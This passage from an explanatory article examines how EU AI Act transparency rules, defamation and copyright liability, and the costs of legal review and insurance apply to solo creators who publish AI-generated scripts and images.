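The exception covers text only. AI pictures, sound and video that could pass for genuine count as deepfakes, and a professional must label them even if someone has reviewed them carefully. Obviously fictional or artistic works can carry a less intrusive label. The European Commission also counts as deepfakes scenes that didn't happen but plausibly could have, so John's pictures of invented murders would probably need a label if he published them for European viewers now.

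### When the writer is also the reviewer

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by "one or more natural persons" with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Spelling corrections, a quick approval, a written policy that nobody applies or a review by another AI system don't count. If AI substantially changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies.

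This definition does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the writer. A solo creator who knows her subject could probably check every fact in a chatbot's draft, accept legal responsibility for it, publish her name and contact details, and leave off the disclosure. This falls short of what accountants call segregation of duties, but she must still know the subject. A retired water engineer might qualify with the lake script, while a creator new to sewage might not. Creators are most tempted to use AI on subjects they don't know, where the exception is hardest to claim.

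A voluntary code of practice gives publishers a standard way to show that they comply. It was published on 10 June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged it adequate. Signatories promise to have a policy for review before publication and to name somebody who holds editorial responsibility, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, but a solo creator usually has none and would have to write some. Her best evidence would be a dated log of the facts she checked and where she checked them.

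The fine for breaking the rule would be small for her. The Act has two limits on fines, and the lower one applies to small businesses. If regulators treated her as a small business and her turnover was €60,000, she could be fined at most 3% of it, or €1,800.

She can also avoid review by adding a label, so the law doesn't force anyone to check a false statement. If creators think, as John did, that labels drive people away, the law gives them more reason to check their work, but also more reason to claim a check that never happened.

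### Who pays when a solo creator gets it wrong?

If the lake video libels Northmere, the creator is the obvious person to sue, even if a chatbot wrote the accusation. Setting up a company may not protect her, because people are usually liable for libels they publish themselves. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation generally has to show that the publisher was at least careless, and it seems careless to publish a chatbot's accusation without checking it.

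Creators can face copyright infringement claims over AI output even if they didn't know it copied anything, according to Loeb & Loeb's *How Creators Can Build Resilient Businesses Amid Technological Change*. In the United States, ignorance can reduce the damages but isn't a defence. John Kulback, the lawyer interviewed there, says a creator who imitates someone's face or voice, "knowingly or not", very likely needs that person's consent.

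A disclaimer about AI helps only when it corrects the false impression that causes the harm. If she labels the brown water as a simulation, viewers won't take it for evidence. But that label doesn't affect the accusation that Northmere's sewage made Ella ill, because it only explains how she made the pictures. A vaguer warning that "AI may make mistakes" might even hurt her, since Northmere could argue that she knew the script was unreliable and published it anyway. The European Commission also says that labelling unlawful material doesn't make it lawful.

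In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A creator who presented the same answer to thousands of viewers as news would be in a much weaker legal position.

### Can the threat of a lawsuit replace review?

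Perhaps nobody needs to review a solo creator's work in advance if she has to pay for the harm it does. She knows her work best and could decide which scripts to show a lawyer. This also avoids giving a network, platform or insurer power over what she says.

Suppose a solo producer can pay a lawyer $400 for advice that would remove a 1-in-50 chance of doing someone $100,000 worth of harm. The advice prevents $2,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. If every victim sued and she could pay in full, she would buy it. If only one victim in five sued, her own expected loss would fall to $400 and she might not bother. If she also had only $10,000 to lose, it would fall to $40. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described this last difficulty as the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay a judgment in full have too little reason to be careful.

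The calculation also assumes that she knows the risk, but a creator who has never heard of contempt of court will put the chance of it at zero.

Liability would have been a weak check in two of the three cases that reached the public. The victims John described were fictional, so no real victim could sue him, and few readers of the summer reading list lost more than time spent looking for a book. Only Medvi's customers, and the real practitioner whose name its site displayed, had an obvious complaint. Liability is also a weak check on the networks of AI news channels about the war in Ukraine, because a victim first has to find out who runs them.

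The threat of a lawsuit works better against publishers with money, a reputation and a known address. Insurance could extend that threat to small creators, because an insurer can pay damages and has seen enough claims to foresee some of the harm. But a creator who uploads straight to YouTube signs no distribution contract that would require her to buy insurance.

### What review would cost an honest creator

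A government could require creators to carry insurance, as many do for drivers, but this would price out people who have done nothing wrong. Typical policies start at $2,500, about as much as David Bianchi's whole AI clip cost, not including the lawyer's fee. A creator who publishes every week would need a policy covering a year's work, which insurers sell. Investigative work generally costs more to insure, so a creator who questions a water company would pay more than one who makes pet videos. A rich company could also raise her costs by threatening to sue.

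Group buying can cut the price of insurance. Members of the International Documentary Association, for example, can get cover below the market rate through a broker, according to Beer and colleagues. The lower price doesn't add any review, but the policy comes with the insurer's clearance steps.

Sharing a lawyer could cost even less. If forty creators each had one risky script a month and a lawyer spent half an hour on each, the lawyer would work 20 hours a month. At $300 an hour, each creator would pay $150 a month. In the United States, ProJourn, a programme of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, has provided volunteer lawyers to review journalists' stories before publication. Most solo creators don't think of themselves as journalists and may not know to ask for this help.

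A shared lawyer would also be more independent than one she hired alone, because he wouldn't lose his job by annoying her. The group could insure only the scripts he has approved. She could still publish over his objection, but without insurance.

Such a group would have its own problems. People with the riskiest scripts would be the most eager to join, and one large claim could use up the cover everybody had paid for. If the lawyer misunderstood the law on children's consent, all forty creators would repeat the mistake. The group would also attract only people who want to get things right, such as Marco Buscaglia, who wrote the reading list, but not John.
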